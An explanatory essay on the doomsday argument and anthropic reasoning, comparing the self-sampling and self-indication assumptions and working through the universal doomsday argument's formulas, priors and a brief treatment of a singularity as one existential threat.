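SSA also leads to strange beliefs about ordinary chance events. Olum describes a gambler about to throw fair dice who will spend any winnings on space colonies, which would lead to a much larger human population. By the reasoning of the doomsday argument, she should think her chance of winning is lower than the normal odds for fair dice. In an example of Bostrom's, Adam and Eve know that any child of theirs will lead to billions of descendants. Adam resolves that they will have a child unless a wounded deer limps past the cave. If they had a child, he would be one of the first of billions of people, which is very unlikely under SSA, so he should expect a deer to appear.

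In a simpler example from Adelstein, a device will destroy the world if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50, and the world faces few other threats. The chance of a 47 is 2%. If 200 billion people will ever live when the device goes off and 200 trillion when it doesn't, our birth rank is 1,000 times as likely in the first case, and taking it into account raises the chance of a 47 to 95%. Under SIA, the chance stays at 2%.

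Ćirković (2001), in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, answers that such objections confuse two kinds of probability. The 2% is a physical fact about the generator, which nobody claims future people can change, while the 95% is the degree of belief of somebody with extra information. Bostrom likewise accepts that Adam may expect the deer, but denies that Adam would cause it to come. He considers Adam one of the unlucky few whom sound reasoning misleads.

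The distinction is right, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. A reliable report from the future would be a good reason to depart from 2%, so the question is whether a birth rank can serve as one. Adelstein thinks it can't, because past events leave traces that can show something improbable happened, but a number the generator hasn't picked yet has left none.

Ćirković's essay also answers this. The fundamental equations of physics hardly distinguish past from future, and on one view of time, future people are as real as past ones. If so, you can be a random draw from all of them. But suppose that in Olum's experiments, the experimenter must fill the first ten rooms before anyone tosses the coin, just as the early birth ranks fill before anyone knows how long humanity will last. To make such a draw, she would have to give you an equal chance of every room that will eventually be occupied,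 and she can't do that unless she already knows how the coin will fall.

### Can one reject both SIA and the doomsday argument?

Adelstein's main claim is that rejecting SIA commits one to accepting the doomsday argument. He imagines an Adam who doesn't know that he is the first human, or even what year it is. Adam thinks it equally likely that the first human never has descendants and that enough follow to make ten billion people in all. He rejects SIA, so he doesn't think a larger population is more likely to include him. He then learns that he is the first human. He was certain to be first if only one person ever exists, but had a one in ten billion chance otherwise, so he must now be almost certain that he will have no descendants. If he next learns that he will have descendants unless twenty coins all land heads, a chance of about one in a million, he should still expect twenty heads,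 at odds of nearly 10,000 to 1.

Adelstein also argues against ignoring one's rank. A rank above 200 billion would prove that humanity has the long future. If a rank below 200 billion counted for nothing, learning one's rank could raise one's confidence in the long future but never lower it. That is impossible, because if one possible result of a test would raise a probability, another must lower it.

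In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) nonetheless reject both. In Bostrom's theory, the reference class can change from one moment to the next, depending partly on what one knows. Someone who knows they live early needn't treat themselves as a random draw from a class that includes people living much later. The doomsday argument then depends on an assumption about the reference class that one doesn't have to make. Adelstein finds it parochial to exclude people merely because they are in the future. His ignorant Adam can't exclude them, because he doesn't know which people are in his future.

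In the derivation by Brewer and colleagues, our existence does not cancel the argument, because the existence of their reasoner, Alice, adds no factor of $N$ to cancel the $1/N$. But the $1/N$ comes from their separate assumption that Alice is equally likely to be any of the people who exist, and a supporter of SIA has no reason to accept that assumption once Alice's rank already identifies her.

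### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is another of Bostrom's thought experiments. In the year 2100, physicists have two remaining candidates for a theory of everything, which they think are equally likely. On the first, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, while on the second it is much bigger and contains a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment that will rule one of them out. A philosopher tells them not to bother because, by SIA, the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

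Under SIA the philosopher is right. When we estimate how many humans will ever live, knowing our birth rank cancels the extra weight that SIA gives to the larger total. In the philosopher's case that extra weight remains, because nobody knows their position among all the observers in the universe.

Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, tried to defend SIA by arguing that the doomsday argument works even for people who don't know their birth rank. If he is right, the philosopher's evidence should also favour the smaller universe, and the two effects would cancel. Bostrom objects that Monton relies on facts such as our coming from Earth. Everyone comes from some planet or region, so everyone would have the same reason to favour the smaller universe, whatever their particular evidence. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*,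 also argues that Monton's defence fails.

Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion. He argues that if a single accepted theory described many universes, some a trillion times larger than others, everybody would agree that we are almost certainly in a large one. The philosopher's case is no different if possible observers count in the same way as actual ones.

Bostrom and Ćirković regard the result as close to a refutation, and they strengthen the objection with a second version. In it, two theories agree about the size of the universe, but on one of them observers are a trillion times more densely packed. The philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 that an experiment will favour the more crowded universe, and he loses. The experiment had only one chance in a million of misleading them, but that only cuts his odds in favour of the crowded universe from a trillion to one to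 a million to one, so he happily makes the same bet again.

Adelstein replies that nobody should be so sure of SIA. Suppose someone gives SIA a 90% chance of being right and gives the other 10% to a rule that makes the two theories equally likely. A simple average then gives the smaller universe a probability of 5%, which is enough to justify an experiment. The same uncertainty also makes the doomsday argument harder to dismiss. With a 90% chance for SIA and 10% for SSA, the average probability that humanity has a short future is about 10%, ten times the prior.

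### Ćirković's further objections

Infinity causes a worse problem than a trillion does. Ćirković points out that under SIA, any theory with infinitely many observers beats every theory with a finite number, however well the finite theory fits the other evidence. One could then rule out a finite universe without making any astronomical observations. Adelstein accepts the even stronger conclusion that SIA gives good reason to think every possible person exists. He notes that some philosophers already hold views from which this might follow, for instance that every possible world is real, or that a good God would create everyone who could exist. This shows that the conclusion isn't absurd in itself, but it is still a lot to infer from the fact that we exist.

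Ćirković also restates the philosopher's case in terms of the region of space we can observe. He estimates that a trillion trillion trillion observers in that region would mean about a million billion in every habitable planetary system. Limits on the available energy make such crowding implausible. A supporter of SIA can answer that the rule applies only when other things are equal, and that physical implausibility belongs in the prior. That is true, but the prior must be very low to offset a large difference in the number of observers. Under SIA, a theory with a prior of one in a billion and a trillion times as many observers as its rival is still favoured by about a thousand to one.

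A third objection, originally Leslie's, concerns scientific predictions. In 1983 the astrophysicist L. S. Marochnik suggested that planets form only around stars at a particular distance from the centre of the galaxy, where the stars orbit in step with the spiral arms. The Sun is close to that distance. Leslie thinks this should count heavily in favour of Marochnik's theory over one on which planets are everywhere. Under SIA, however, if the two theories were equally probable before SIA was applied, they are still equally probable once the Sun's position is taken into account. According to Olum, the Sun's position does support Marochnik's theory, but only enough to make up for the low probability it had before that evidence was considered, because it allowed so few observers. Ćirković thinks this begs the question, since the only reason for that low probability is SIA itself.

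### Should theories with more observers start with lower odds?

Olum suggests one way the physicists could answer the philosopher. Suppose a stranger promises you $10 tomorrow for $1 today. If you care only about the average return and still refuse, you must think the chance of payment is below 10%. If you also refuse a promise of $10 million, you must think the chance is below one in ten million. To keep refusing as the promised payment grows, you have to lower the probability you give it at least as fast. Perhaps a theory of the universe should likewise lose probability in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the philosopher's factor of a trillion.

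SIA needs some protection of this kind anyway. Olum imagines a crank who claims that every planet has $10^{10^{100}}$ copies on "other planes". Unless the prior probability of this claim is smaller than one in $10^{10^{100}}$, SIA makes it probable, even if every reputable scientist rejects it.

Ćirković isn't persuaded by the example of the stranger. He says he would gladly hand over the dollar for a promised $10 million if nothing else seemed suspicious. He suggests a slot machine as a cleaner comparison, since a machine has no motive to cheat. People, he argues, are more willing to put $1 into a machine that advertises $1 million than into one that advertises $10.

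Bostrom and Ćirković have a more serious objection to the lower priors. Scientists do prefer simple theories, but by this they mean fewer independent assumptions, not less matter, and cosmologists show no reluctance to believe in an enormous universe. Nor does a penalty for size help with the second version of the thought experiment, where both universes are equally large. For that, the penalty has to apply to the number of observers. If we divide the prior by $N$ and then apply SIA and the birth rank as before, we get

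$$P(N \mid n) \propto \frac{1}{N}\cdot N\cdot\frac{P(N)}{N} = \frac{P(N)}{N}.$$

This is the same as Carter and Leslie's rule. A penalty large enough to remove the presumptuous philosopher's confidence in every case also brings back the doomsday argument. A penalty on the size of the universe alone would avoid this, since the length of humanity's future doesn't change that size, but the philosopher would still be confident that the universe is crowded. A supporter of SIA therefore has to accept some version of the philosopher's conclusion.

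### SSA and the vanished multitude

SSA can lead to presumptuous conclusions too. In another of Adelstein's examples, archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric humans just like us once lived. A philosopher who follows SSA tells them that the data must be wrong, because if so many people had lived before us, it would be very unlikely for us to come so late.

Suppose the vanished population numbered one quadrillion and the rest of humanity, ignoring the future, numbers 117 billion. The chance of being in the later group is about 1 in 8,500, so SSA favours the hypothesis that the earlier people never existed by about 8,500 to 1. SIA gives the larger population about 8,500 times more weight because it contains more people, which cancels SSA's preference and leaves the strength of the archaeologists' evidence unchanged.

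The same would happen with an extinct alien civilisation. If explorers found its ruins and couldn't tell whether billions or quadrillions had lived there, a philosopher who used SSA could favour the lower figure before anyone started to dig. A narrower reference class that left out aliens would avoid this. Leaving out Adelstein's prehistoric humans is much harder, because SSA's standard examples depend on including people from other centuries.

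### Why no experiment has settled it

Telling the rules apart requires a case where the number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true and only one of the hypotheses is realised.

SSA gives different odds if the experiment is repeated. If God tosses the coin many times, there will almost certainly be many groups of ten and many groups of a thousand. All these people actually exist, so even under SSA you should expect to be in a large group, and learning that your room number is low then brings the odds back to nearly even. Olum counts this in favour of SIA, because SSA's odds for a single toss are so different from the odds a gambler should use over many tosses. Leslie accepts the difference and concludes that long-run betting is the wrong guide to a case like this. Since humanity has only one history, neither can produce a run of results to convince the other. Bets also raise the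 separate question of whose winnings one should care about.

*Doomsday, Sampling Assumptions, and Bayes* suggests using animals to test SSA. Some 100 million billion mammals may have lived in the past ten million years, compared with about 100 billion humans. If mammals are conscious and belong in our reference class, we had about one chance in a million of being human, so SSA strongly favours the view that most mammals are not conscious. The post therefore counts growing evidence of animal consciousness against SSA. But somebody who prefers SSA can avoid this prediction by excluding other mammals from the reference class.

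Quantum mechanics doesn't help either. On the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch, so a quantum coin toss would produce both the ten people and the thousand. SSA then gives the same answer as SIA, but on an interpretation with a single outcome the two differ. Olum finds it absurd that the risk of a disaster should depend on how one interprets quantum mechanics. Bostrom and Ćirković agree that SSA has this consequence but don't consider it a fault. They think it would be interesting if counting observers could help to decide between the interpretations.

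In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) agreed that SIA cancels the doomsday argument completely but disagreed about whether to accept SIA. For their calculations, they assumed that SIA is false and that one is a random draw only from observers who actually exist. They included the observers in every civilisation in the universe, which changes the argument even without SIA.

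## If there are many civilisations, what share of them grow large?

Imagine a universe with a hundred civilisations. Ninety die out after 200 billion people have lived in each, and the other ten continue until each has had 200 trillion. About 99% of all people live in the ten large civilisations, so anyone who knew nothing else should expect to be in one of those. If they then learn that they are among the first 200 billion people in their own civilisation, the chance that it is a large one falls to 10%, because all hundred civilisations contain the same number of people who could learn this, and ten of the hundred are large.

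The chance that our civilisation grows large is then the share of civilisations that do. Someone in a large civilisation is 1,000 times less likely to be early, but each large civilisation also has 1,000 times as many people one could be, so the two factors cancel. SIA cancels the ordinary doomsday argument in the same way, except that here all the people exist, so someone who follows SSA has to count them too.

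Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, made this point and then showed that the argument still applies in another form. The example assumed we know what share of civilisations grow large, but nobody does. If the share is 10%, only about one person in a hundred is among the first 200 billion in their civilisation. If it is 0.1%, about half of all people are. Our being among the first 200 billion in our civilisation is therefore evidence that few civilisations grow large. We have no reason to think ours is an exception, so our own chance of growing large falls too.

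Knobe and colleagues call this the universal doomsday argument. *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (Gerig, 2012) presented a many-worlds version, and Gerig and colleagues later worked out how strong the argument is.

### What has to be true of the other civilisations

Knobe and colleagues inferred that there are many civilisations from the theory of cosmic inflation, which says that the early universe expanded extremely fast. In practically all versions of the theory, inflation never stops everywhere, and the region where it has stopped, which includes everything we can see, is infinite. Quantum mechanics allows only a finite number of distinct histories in a finite region, so every possible history happens infinitely many times. There would be infinitely many copies of the Earth as it is today. People on some of them would settle their galaxy, while others would be hit by an asteroid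 next year.

If there are infinitely many civilisations, dividing the number that grow large by the total gives no definite share. Knobe and colleagues therefore count the civilisations inside a sphere and let the sphere expand until the ratio approaches a fixed value. Gerig and colleagues assume only that the universe is large enough to contain many civilisations, and that either it is finite or the problems with infinity have been solved. It doesn't matter if the other civilisations are too far away for us ever to detect. Their exact number doesn't matter either, because doubling the number of each kind leaves the proportions unchanged. But if ours were the only civilisation, the share would be either 0% or 100%, and the ordinary doomsday argument would apply.

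The two halves of the reasoning also need different reference classes. For the cancellation, it is enough to include copies of humanity with different futures, and nobody could reasonably leave them out, since the people in them can't tell their situation from ours. The claim that few civilisations grow large also needs the class to include the later inhabitants of large civilisations, including any machine minds among them. If the class contained only people in our exact position, all of them would find themselves early whatever share of civilisations grew large, so we couldn't learn anything about that share from being early.

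### From the share that grow large to our own chances

Let $f_L$ be the share of civilisations that grow large. A small civilisation has $N_S$ people and a large one has $N_L$, and the size ratio is $R = N_L/N_S$. The evidence is that we are among the first $N_S$ people in our civilisation; call this $D$. Every civilisation, large or small, contains $N_S$ people for whom $D$ is true. The average number of people per civilisation is $f_L N_L + (1-f_L)N_S$. Under SSA, the probability of $D$ is the first number divided by the second:

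$$P(D \mid f_L) = \frac{N_S}{f_L N_L + (1-f_L)N_S} = \frac{1}{1 + f_L(R-1)}.$$

Suppose $R$ is a million. If no civilisation grows large, $D$ is certain. If one in a million does, the chance of $D$ is 1/2, since half of all people then live in large civilisations. The chance drops to about one in 10,000 if 1% of civilisations grow large and to one in a million if they all do. When the share that grow large is below one in a million, the chance of $D$ hardly changes, because large civilisations then contain only a small part of all people. We therefore can't use the argument to distinguish a universe where one civilisation in a billion grows large from one where none do.

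Olum had already noted in a 2004 paper (abstract in the *Preprint archive*) that our position fits badly with an optimistic view. Unless large civilisations are extraordinarily rare, nearly everyone lives in one, but we don't. He concluded that there must be an important flaw either in our picture of the universe and its civilisations or in this kind of reasoning. The universal doomsday argument rests on the assumption that the reasoning is sound, so the flaw must be in the picture.

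Bayes' rule turns a prior density $P(f_L)$ into a posterior. For any particular $f_L$, the chance that our own civilisation grows large is just $f_L$, so our overall chance is the average of $f_L$ over the posterior:

$$P(\text{large} \mid D) = \frac{\displaystyle\int_0^1 \frac{f_L\,P(f_L)}{1+f_L(R-1)}\,df_L}{\displaystyle\int_0^1 \frac{P(f_L)}{1+f_L(R-1)}\,df_L}.$$

Gerig and colleagues start with a uniform prior, on which every value of $f_L$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. They think this reasonable for somebody with little quantitative information about the dangers. The integral in the denominator is then $\ln R/(R-1)$, and the whole expression simplifies to

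$$P(\text{large} \mid D) = \frac{1}{\ln R} - \frac{1}{R-1}.$$

Taking $D$ into account lowers the chance from 50% to 7.2% if $R$ is a million, 4.8% if $R$ is a billion, and 3.6% if $R$ is a trillion. With the same 50% prior, the ordinary doomsday argument gives $1/(R+1)$, or one in a billion when $R$ is a billion.

These percentages are easy to misread. Gizmodo's *Can the Doomsday Argument predict our odds of survival?* reported the result as between 1% and 10% of civilisations making it. But 7% is an average over very different possibilities. The posterior probability that the share is no more than $f$ is

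$$P(f_L \le f \mid D) = \frac{\ln\left(1+f(R-1)\right)}{\ln R}.$$

For $R$ equal to a million, this gives an even chance that fewer than one civilisation in a thousand grows large. There is a one-in-six chance that more than 10% do, and a 5% chance that more than half do. Most of the 7% comes from these optimistic cases. Someone who reasons this way should think the true share is probably far below 7% but could be much higher.

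### Why the prior near zero matters most

The uniform prior gives us an initial 50% chance of growing large, but so do many other priors, and they give very different results. Garisto (2020) works through several cases in *How to Select Observers*. The table applies his approach to priors with a mean of 50%, with $R$ equal to a billion.

| What one believes about $f_L$ beforehand | Chance that ours grows large, after $D$ |
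| --- | --- |
| It is exactly 50% | 50% |
| It is somewhere between 40% and 60%, all values equally likely | 49% |
| It is 25% or 75%, with equal probability | 38% |
| It is 5% or 95%, with equal probability | 9.5% |
| It is anywhere from 0% to 100%, all values equally likely | 4.8% |
| It is 0.5% or 99.5%, with equal probability | 1% |
| It is 0% or 100%, with equal probability | One in a billion |

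Someone who is sure of the share learns nothing from being early, even if the share is only 50%. The last row assumes that all civilisations have the same fate. Gerig and colleagues note that this assumption alone is enough to bring back the ordinary doomsday argument, and it does so at full strength because having many civilisations no longer helps. In practice, the strength of the argument therefore depends on how far the fates of civilisations vary together.

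A simpler formula explains the pattern. If the prior gives no weight to shares below about $1/R$, then

$$P(\text{large} \mid D) \approx \left[\int_0^1 \frac{P(f_L)}{f_L}\,df_L\right]^{-1}.$$

This is the harmonic mean of $f_L$, a kind of average that small values dominate. Suppose someone is almost certain that half of all civilisations grow large, but allows one chance in a million that only one in a billion does. If $R$ is a trillion, their chance of being in a civilisation that grows large falls from 50% to about 0.1%, because the probability of the pessimistic scenario rises from one in a million to above 99%. The evidence can't raise the odds of any scenario by more than a factor of $R$, so a scenario with a prior well below $1/R$ never matters.

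This makes the calculation hard to use, because the answer depends on the probability that the share is one in a billion. Few people have a considered opinion on whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, though they can usually say whether they think a share is nearer 10% or 50%.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering tests this with priors that pile up near zero. Its author, who now doubts SSA, derived the result for the uniform prior independently and found the paper by Gerig and colleagues only afterwards. The essay's priors have the form

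$$P(f_L) = (1-y)\,f_L^{-y}, \qquad 0 \le y < 1,$$

which is uniform when $y$ is 0 and more pessimistic as $y$ rises. For large $R$ and positive $y$, the odds against growing large come out at very roughly $R^y$.

| Prior | Chance beforehand | Odds against, $R = 10^3$ | Odds against, $R = 10^6$ | Odds against, $R = 10^{15}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $y = 0$ | 50% | 6 to 1 | 12.8 to 1 | 34 to 1 |
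| $y = 1/2$ | 33% | 50 to 1 | 1,571 to 1 | 50 million to 1 |
| $y = 2/3$ | 25% | 136 to 1 | 12,000 to 1 | 12 billion to 1 |

The starting chances in these rows differ by at most a factor of two, but for the largest $R$, the final odds differ by a factor of several hundred million. None of the three priors is obviously unreasonable. The essay suggests $y = 3/4$, which gives a 71% chance that at most a quarter of civilisations grow large, and many people would accept that.

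### How large is a large civilisation?

The table also shows that even an enormous error in the size ratio $R$ makes little difference under the uniform prior, because $R$ enters only through its logarithm. Reducing Suffering takes Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in our supercluster of galaxies, assumes such a civilisation lasts ten billion years, and divides by the 100 billion people born so far, which gives an $R$ between $10^{20}$ and $10^{35}$. Across that range, the chance of growing large under the uniform prior falls only from 2.2% to 1.2%. With $y = 1/2$, it starts at less than one in ten billion and falls by a factor of tens of millions.

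Real civilisations come in more than two sizes. In an appendix, Gerig and colleagues let them have any size, and the rule becomes

$$P(\text{scenario} \mid D) \propto \frac{P(\text{scenario})}{\text{average number of people per civilisation}}.$$

Gerig and colleagues then return to considering only two population sizes, because they expect a civilisation either to stay on one planet until some disaster destroys it or to spread through its galaxy. This leaves out civilisations that survive for a long time without spreading. For example, every civilisation in one universe might live on as sustainable farmers and reach 14 trillion people, while in another universe 99% die young and 1% reach $10^{20}$. The average population per civilisation is about 70,000 times higher in the second universe, so under the general rule the evidence favours the first by that factor, even though all its civilisations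 last a long time. "Long-lived" in Gerig and colleagues' sense therefore refers to population, and a low $f_L$ doesn't mean that most civilisations meet with disaster.

### Is this really a different argument?

Garisto denies that universal doomsday can occur without ordinary doomsday. The average of $f_L$ after taking the evidence into account is, by definition, the chance that our own civilisation grows large, so if one falls, the other does too. If our position gives us no information about whether our own civilisation will grow large, it gives us none about the others either.

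Garisto is right about the arithmetic, and Gerig and colleagues use the same equation. They disagree mostly about what to call the effect. Garisto calls any fall in our own chances a doomsday effect. Knobe and colleagues use "the ordinary doomsday argument" only for reasoning that applies to our civilisation in particular. With many civilisations, no such reasoning remains, because our chances fall only as a result of every civilisation's chances falling.

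Garisto raises a more substantial issue about what the prior describes. A uniform prior normally means that $f_L$ has one true value, which we don't know. But suppose the universe has many regions with different conditions, and each value of $f_L$ is equally common among them. We would then be a random draw from the people in all the regions. Regions where many civilisations grow large have more people, and this cancels the evidence from being early, so our chance of growing large would stay at 50%. The uniform prior gives 5% only if one value of $f_L$ is real and the others are merely possible. SIA removes the effect even then, because it also counts the people who would have existed at the other values.

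For most of the things that might stop a civilisation, there seems to be a single true survival rate that we don't know. For example, either most civilisations can survive the invention of nuclear weapons or most can't. But if basic physical conditions vary across the universe and affect how easily a civilisation survives, some of our uncertainty is about where we are, and that part doesn't count towards the update.

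### Several threats at once

A single uniform prior treats everything that could stop a civilisation as one obstacle. Gerig and colleagues next consider $N$ independent threats, with a separate uniform prior for the share of civilisations that survive each. The share that grow large is the product

$$f_L = f_1 f_2 \cdots f_N,$$

so its prior average is $1/2^N$. To find the whole distribution, they take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. If $f_i$ is uniform, $-\ln f_i$ follows an exponential distribution, and adding $N$ of these gives a gamma distribution. Converted back, the prior is

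$$P(f_L) = \frac{|\ln f_L|^{N-1}}{(N-1)!}.$$

More threats make very small shares much more likely. The prior probability that fewer than 1% of civilisations grow large is 1% with one threat, 5.6% with two and 16% with three. After the evidence, when $\ln R$ is much larger than $N$, the chance that our civilisation grows large is approximately

$$P(\text{large} \mid D) \approx \frac{N!}{(\ln R)^N}.$$

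The table gives results for $R$ equal to a billion, so $\ln R$ is 20.7. The approximation is close to the exact values, which come from a longer formula in the paper. The last column shows the ordinary argument's result for the same starting chance.

| Threats | Chance beforehand | Approximate chance after $D$ | Exact chance after $D$ | Ordinary argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 1 in 1 billion |
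| 2 | 25% | 0.47% | 0.46% | 1 in 3 billion |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.067% | 0.066% | 1 in 7 billion |

With three threats, the evidence cuts the chance by a factor of about 190, compared with nearly a billion under the ordinary argument. Gerig and colleagues therefore describe their result as only mildly pessimistic when threats are few. But with five threats, the chance falls to about 3 in 100,000.

It isn't clear how to count threats, however. Nuclear war could count as one threat, or as two if accidental and deliberate war are treated separately. If each threat gets its own uniform prior, splitting nuclear war in two changes the answer from 4.8% to 0.46%, although nobody has learned anything about nuclear war. A uniform prior is supposed to express ignorance, but giving one to each half of a threat isn't equivalent to giving one to the whole. To be consistent, anyone who splits a threat has to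 use a more optimistic prior for each half, and the paper gives no rule for how much more optimistic.

### An unknown number of threats

Nobody knows how many threats a civilisation will face. Gerig and colleagues point out that no one before the 1930s could have imagined nuclear war. They assume that a fixed share $q$ of civilisations survives each threat, so a share $q^N$ survives all $N$ threats. They treat $N$ as uncertain, set $q$ to 1/2 and compare two priors for $N$.

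The first is half of a bell curve, with the probability of $N$ threats proportional to $e^{-(N/N_0)^2}$. With $N_0$ equal to 5, the average number of threats is a little under three. The other is exponential, with

$$P_N = (1-s)\,s^N.$$

With $s$ equal to 3/4, each additional threat is three quarters as likely as the one before, and the average is exactly three. The two priors also agree closely about a civilisation's chances before the evidence. The paper prints these as 0.81 for the bell curve and 0.8 for the exponential, but both figures are about twice what its own formulas give. For the exponential prior, the correct calculation is

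$$P(\text{large}) = \frac{1-s}{1-sq} = \frac{0.25}{0.625} = 0.4,$$

and the paper's formula for the bell curve gives 0.41. Since both are wrong by the same factor, the comparison still holds.

The two priors give very different chances of growing large after updating on the evidence. For $R$ equal to a billion, the bell curve gives about 0.02, while the exponential gives about $4 \times 10^{-6}$, thousands of times smaller.

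The reason is that the priors give very different probabilities to large numbers of threats. If there are twenty threats and half of all civilisations survive each, only about one in a million survives them all. The exponential prior gives a probability of about 0.3% to there being twenty or more threats, while the bell curve gives about three in a hundred million. Hardly anyone would notice this difference when choosing a prior, because both treat such cases as very unlikely. But the evidence can multiply the odds of these cases by up to a million, which raises 0.3% to near certainty and three in a hundred million to at most about 3%.

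Gerig and colleagues find that the size of the update under the exponential prior depends on whether $s$ or $q$ is larger. If $s$ is less than $q$, one's confidence in additional threats falls faster than a civilisation's chance of surviving them, and the update is mild. For example, with $s$ at 0.4 and $q$ at 0.5, the chance of growing large falls from 75% to about 33%. If $s$ is greater than $q$, long lists of threats dominate the posterior, and the chance falls as a power of $R$ rather than as a power of its logarithm.

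The bell curve isn't safe either if it is wide enough. For sufficiently large $R$, the posterior chance is about

$$P(\text{large} \mid D) \approx \tfrac12\,e^{-0.12\,N_0^2}.$$

Doubling $N_0$ from 5 to 10 raises the average number of threats to between five and six and lowers the chance to about 3 in a million, if $R$ is above about 20 billion. Gerig and colleagues conclude that, with the priors they considered, probably no more than a few per cent of civilisations grow large. This is a fair summary, but their results range from a few per cent down to a few in a million.

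### A singularity as one of the threats

Whether this reasoning applies to a singularity depends on a distinction that Knobe and colleagues draw between universal and particular dooms. The number of asteroids in a typical solar system affects civilisations everywhere, so if we are unsure of that number, our early position is a reason to raise our estimate of it. Our position is no reason to think it more likely that a particular asteroid is on course for the Earth, because that asteroid would threaten only us. Knobe and colleagues recommend worrying more about the possibility of many undetected asteroids than about the orbit of any one of them, and more about underestimating how deadly supernovas are than about a particular nearby star exploding. Turchin's *A Meta-Doomsday Argument* likewise suggests that people who take the argument seriously should pay more attention to universal risks.

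By this test, a singularity is a universal danger to the extent that it causes the same problems everywhere. If any species would find it very hard to control machines much more intelligent than itself, all civilisations that build such machines face the same difficulty. A careless decision in one laboratory on Earth, by contrast, is a particular danger.

Suppose that a singularity is one of three independent threats, and that the chance of surviving each has a uniform prior. Before considering the evidence, we expect 50% of the civilisations that face a singularity to come through it and remain able to grow. With $R$ equal to a billion, the formulas of Gerig and colleagues imply that this average should fall to 13%. In general, it falls to very roughly $N/\ln R$. This is proportionally a much smaller fall than that in the chance of growing large, from 12.5% to 0.066%, because the latter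 combines the reductions in the chances of surviving all three threats.

They share it equally, because the evidence doesn't distinguish a singularity from a pandemic. If research showed that the other two threats were harmless, the average for the singularity would fall further, from 13% to 4.8%, because the singularity alone would then have to account for our early position.

The universal doomsday argument can raise our estimate of a risk only if we are uncertain about the risk's general level, not if we merely expect some civilisations to be unlucky. Suppose we knew that exactly half of all civilisations survive a singularity, and kept the uniform priors for the other two threats. The chance of growing large would still be 12.5% before we considered the evidence. Afterwards it would be 0.25% instead of 0.066%, and our estimate of the singularity's danger wouldn't change.

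None of this gives the share of civilisations that *reach* a singularity. If civilisations face three threats in turn, including the singularity, and 1% survive each one, then one in a million grows large. Every civilisation reaches the singularity if it is the first threat, but only one in 10,000 does if it is the last. The share that grow large and the probability of finding ourselves early are the same in both cases, so we can't infer the order from our position.

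A civilisation might also grow large without a singularity, or come through one and stay small. If $r$ is the share that reach a singularity, $g$ is the share of those that then grow large, and $h$ is the share of the others that grow large anyway, then

$$f_L = r\,g + (1-r)\,h.$$

The probability of our birth rank depends only on the total share of civilisations that grow large. Suppose that $h$ is zero and one civilisation in a thousand grows large. This could be because all of them reach a singularity and one in a thousand grows large afterwards, or because one in a thousand reaches a singularity and all of those grow large. Our birth rank doesn't change the odds between these two explanations, just as it doesn't change the odds between an early end and a fatal singularity.

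A low $f_L$ does limit $r$ for somebody who already has a view about $g$. Since $r\,g$ can't be greater than $f_L$, at most $f_L/g$ of all civilisations can reach a singularity. If 1% of all civilisations grow large, and half of those that reach a singularity grow large, then at most 2% reach one. If instead only 1% of those that reach a singularity grow large, the limit is 100%, so every civilisation could reach one.

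## Does that result hold if existing counts as evidence?

Under SIA, the universal doomsday argument fails in the same way as the ordinary one, as Gerig and colleagues accept. If two theories agree on the number of civilisations, the one with larger civilisations has more people in total. SIA therefore gives that theory extra weight, which cancels the evidence against it from our being early.

This cancellation works only while a larger population makes your existence more likely. A lottery player who already holds almost every ticket can barely improve their chance of winning by buying more. Similarly, if the universe is so large that someone like you almost certainly exists somewhere, further observers may not make your existence any more likely, and nothing would then cancel the evidence from being early.

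### A Devil who may stop the process

Gerig turns this into a thought experiment. God makes a million numbered rooms and starts filling them with people, one at a time. If the Devil exists, he arrives once ten rooms are filled and destroys the rest. You start out thinking the Devil is as likely to exist as not, then find yourself in room 7. The Devil represents whatever ends civilisations early.

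Gerig imagines a pool of $N$ possible people. Each time God creates someone, he picks from the pool at random, and he can pick the same person again. If he creates $x$ people, the chance that you are among them is

$$P(\text{you exist}) = 1-\left(1-\frac1N\right)^x.$$

When $x$ is much smaller than $N$, the chance that you exist is about $x/N$. The chance that you exist and are in room 7 is then $10/N \times 1/10$ with the Devil and $10^6/N \times 1/10^6$ without him. Both equal $1/N$, so the odds stay even. But when $x$ is much larger than $N$, you are almost certain to exist, and increasing $x$ further barely raises that chance.

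Gerig then allows for so many civilisations, each with its own set of rooms, that every possible person almost certainly exists. The Devil stops either all of the civilisations or none. Gerig sets $N$ to $2^{10^{15}}$, a figure based on the number of possible neural connections in a human brain, and gives each of the four hypotheses a prior of 1/4.

| Hypothesis | Chance that you exist | Chance of room 7 if you do | Product, including the prior | Final probability |
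| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devil, one civilisation | $10/N$ | 1/10 | $1/(4N)$ | About 0 |
| Devil, many civilisations | About 1 | 1/10 | 1/40 | 0.99999 |
| No Devil, one civilisation | $10^6/N$ | 1 in a million | $1/(4N)$ | About 0 |
| No Devil, many civilisations | About 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in 4 million | 0.00001 |

He concludes that many civilisations exist and that nearly all of them, including ours, end early.

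The near certainty about an early end partly reflects Gerig's choice of hypotheses, on which either all civilisations end early or none do. He also tried adding the hypothesis that each civilisation has an even chance of ending early, but its final probability was only 0.00002. If instead every share of civilisations ending early, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely beforehand, the later formula of Gerig and colleagues gives our civilisation an 8.7% chance of filling all its rooms in the same crowded universe.

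Gerig's other conclusion, that there are many civilisations, is even more extreme. If the Devil exists, the odds in favour of many civilisations over one are $N/10$ to 1, a number with about 300 trillion digits. This looks like the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning. Gerig replies that the philosopher's mistake is to be certain that the number of possible people is enormous and that no other theory with many people is true. Once your existence is likely, a theory with still more people gains no advantage, so a prior of one in a thousand is low enough to dismiss Olum's crank. This reply does remove the advantage of ever larger universes, but Gerig still infers a vast number of civilisations from the fact that he exists.

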